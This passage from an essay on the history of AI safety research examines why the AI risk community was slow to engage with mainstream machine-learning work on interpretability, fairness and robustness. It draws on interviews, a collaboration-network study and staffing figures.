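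In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI. Speakers often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues, but many then discussed their own research on topics such as control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would also matter for advanced systems. They were working on problems related to those of the AI risk community but did not want to belong to the same field.

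Amodei, whom Conn interviewed with the risk researcher Seth Baum, came to safety through his work on speech recognition. He noticed that a system trained on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers did terribly on noisy or accented speech. He also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he described as coming from outside the field, and found their work "quite thought provoking". But as a researcher, he wanted to focus for now on the kinds of system people had actually built.

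When Amodei looked for earlier research on his concerns, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered. Papers on the different problems had little to do with each other, often dealt with one application, and in many cases predated the recent advances in neural networks. Someone outside the field would have had even more trouble assembling them. *Concrete Problems* was partly an attempt to collect this literature, so the earlier lack of such a guide may explain some of the delay.

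The risk community also had gaps in its knowledge of machine learning. In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt described systems that watch an expert drive and infer the goals behind the driving. Yudkowsky replied that he had not heard of this as a kind of reinforcement learning. One remark is weak evidence, but the technique was directly relevant to his central problem of how to give a machine the right goals.

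The two groups also used different concepts. In the usual framework of machine learning, as Ngo describes it, a designer sets an agent's goal by writing a reward function. This framework had no obvious place for telling an AI what to do in plain language. Researchers worried about advanced AI had their own vocabulary, and translating it into terms that mainstream researchers accepted was slow and unrewarding. Ngo thinks mainstream researchers sometimes rejected the ideas behind it because accepting them would have threatened their careers and identities. But some of the terms he cites, such as "mesa-optimizers", entered general use only in 2019, so they can't explain a delay that began in 2013.

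This caution extended to published papers. Hendrycks later explained that he and his coauthors wrote their 2021 survey of safety problems for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of threats to humanity's survival. This suggests that earlier mainstream papers may also have left out some of their authors' motives.

Roytburg and Miller made the only large measurement of the separation. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They labeled each author as safety only, ethics only or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers, and recorded who wrote papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side.

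That figure needs some care. Among safety authors, 73.5% of collaborations stayed within safety, and among ethics authors 68.2% stayed within ethics. For each collaboration across the divide, there were therefore 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. This gives

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

which matches the published total exactly and leaves no room for anyone else. The calculation thus seems to omit authors with the mixed label, who made up 51% of those with at least two papers. Among the rest, collaboration without regard to sides would have produced a figure of about 50%, so the separation is real. But it describes the half of the field that the keywords placed wholly on one side.

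The comparison is also between safety and ethics, not between the AI risk community and mainstream machine learning, and it is most relevant to the fairness research. The data begin in 2020, so they can show that a separation persisted but not that it caused the earlier delay. Distrust may have helped maintain the separation. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics researchers' complaint that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people AI is already harming. Some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

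The links depended heavily on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed on one side rose to 90.7%. The community was so small in 2014 that a single person who knew both literatures could have mattered even more.

### Too few people

MIRI's research team had only about six members in 2016, and the whole field was still small years later. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites a 2023 estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Hendrycks argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the problems in his 2021 survey needed thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety. He did not think the discussion could stay within effective altruism, the charitable movement that many people worried about AI belonged to.

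A shortage of people explains the lack of experiments well. A group of six cannot attack image classifiers, design new ways to visualize them and prove theorems about logical uncertainty at the same time. It explains the lack of citations less well, because reading a paper takes a few hours. Six authors covered most of the relevant literature in *Concrete Problems*, and two of them, Amodei and Steinhardt, had attended the October 2013 meeting.

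The shortage resulted partly from choices described in the other explanations. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that technical research attracted more of the very able people MIRI wanted than strategy research did. MIRI looked for them through workshops on its own kind of mathematics, though Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. If MIRI had recruited deep learning researchers instead, it would have had people who already knew the new papers.

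### Which strands came first

Each explanation leads to an expectation about the order in which the community would take up mainstream work.

| Explanation | Likely to come early | Likely to come late |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's strategy | Interpretability | Mistakes of image classifiers |
| Wrong forecast | Fairness criteria that apply to any predictor | Work specific to deep networks |
| Expecting industry to fix it | Interpretability, fairness | Robustness |
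| Fear of speeding AI up | Fairness | Human feedback, interpretability |
| Social distance | Strands with a personal link | Strands without one |
| Too few people | No particular strand | No particular strand |

The arguments in the 2016 agendas used adversarial examples and research on confidence, but the agendas only mentioned interpretability and fairness. Interpretability then became one of the largest areas of safety research, while fairness mostly remained a separate field.

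The early use of adversarial examples is evidence that the whole community didn't share MIRI's 2013 reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that people expected companies to fix the weakness, since people can cite a flaw without planning to work on it. Interpretability's slow start has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on any of these views. The first tools showed that a unit responded to grass or dog faces, while MIRI wanted to know what a highly capable system was trying to do.

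Interpretability and fairness started from similar positions. *Concrete Problems* listed both as related fields, and Critch later estimated that they had been about equally neglected in 2015. Commercial neglect therefore can't explain why the community embraced only interpretability. Fear of speeding AI up can't explain it either, because that would have been a reason to prefer fairness. Visualizing a network's internals had helped engineers improve it, while a fairness criterion rarely makes a system more capable.

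A mistaken forecast about neural networks doesn't explain why the AI risk community was slow to use fairness research either. Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness and the later impossibility theorems apply to any system that makes predictions, so researchers who expected AI to come from some other technology had as much reason to read them as anyone else.

Personal links could explain the contrast between interpretability and fairness research. Chris Olah had made some of the best-known visualizations of what neural networks learn, and Amodei described him as his main coauthor on *Concrete Problems*. None of that paper's six authors was known for research on fairness. The later finding that a few authors accounted for most of the links between safety and ethics makes it plausible that one person could connect two fields. But the comparison rests on a single case for each field, and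 Olah may have joined the risk community because his subject already suited its concerns.

Interpretability did suit them. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* laments that AI researchers have stopped trying to understand minds, but it credits interpretability researchers with laying "an important foundation stone" for a future science of artificial minds. A theorist could therefore value their work without giving up hope for a deeper theory. Fairness research offered definitions of acceptable treatment, which matter less to someone whose main fear is that a system will ignore every definition it is given.

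Even so, researchers in the risk community could see that fairness failures were relevant. Amodei told Conn that his interest in safety had been strengthened in part by a Google photo program that labeled people of color as gorillas. He traced the error to both the classifier and its training data, and said the machine lacked the context to know that some mistakes are far worse than others. This treats the case as a reliability problem. A fairness researcher would also have asked whether the program made more errors on photographs of some groups than of others, the kind of comparison ProPublica had published for COMPAS three months earlier.

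The risk community's interest in verification is harder to explain by personal links. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 agenda cited outside research on verification, but none on adversarial examples or visualization. Verification promised guarantees, which the risk community had wanted all along. That match with existing goals was enough to get mainstream research onto the agenda without someone like Olah to introduce it.
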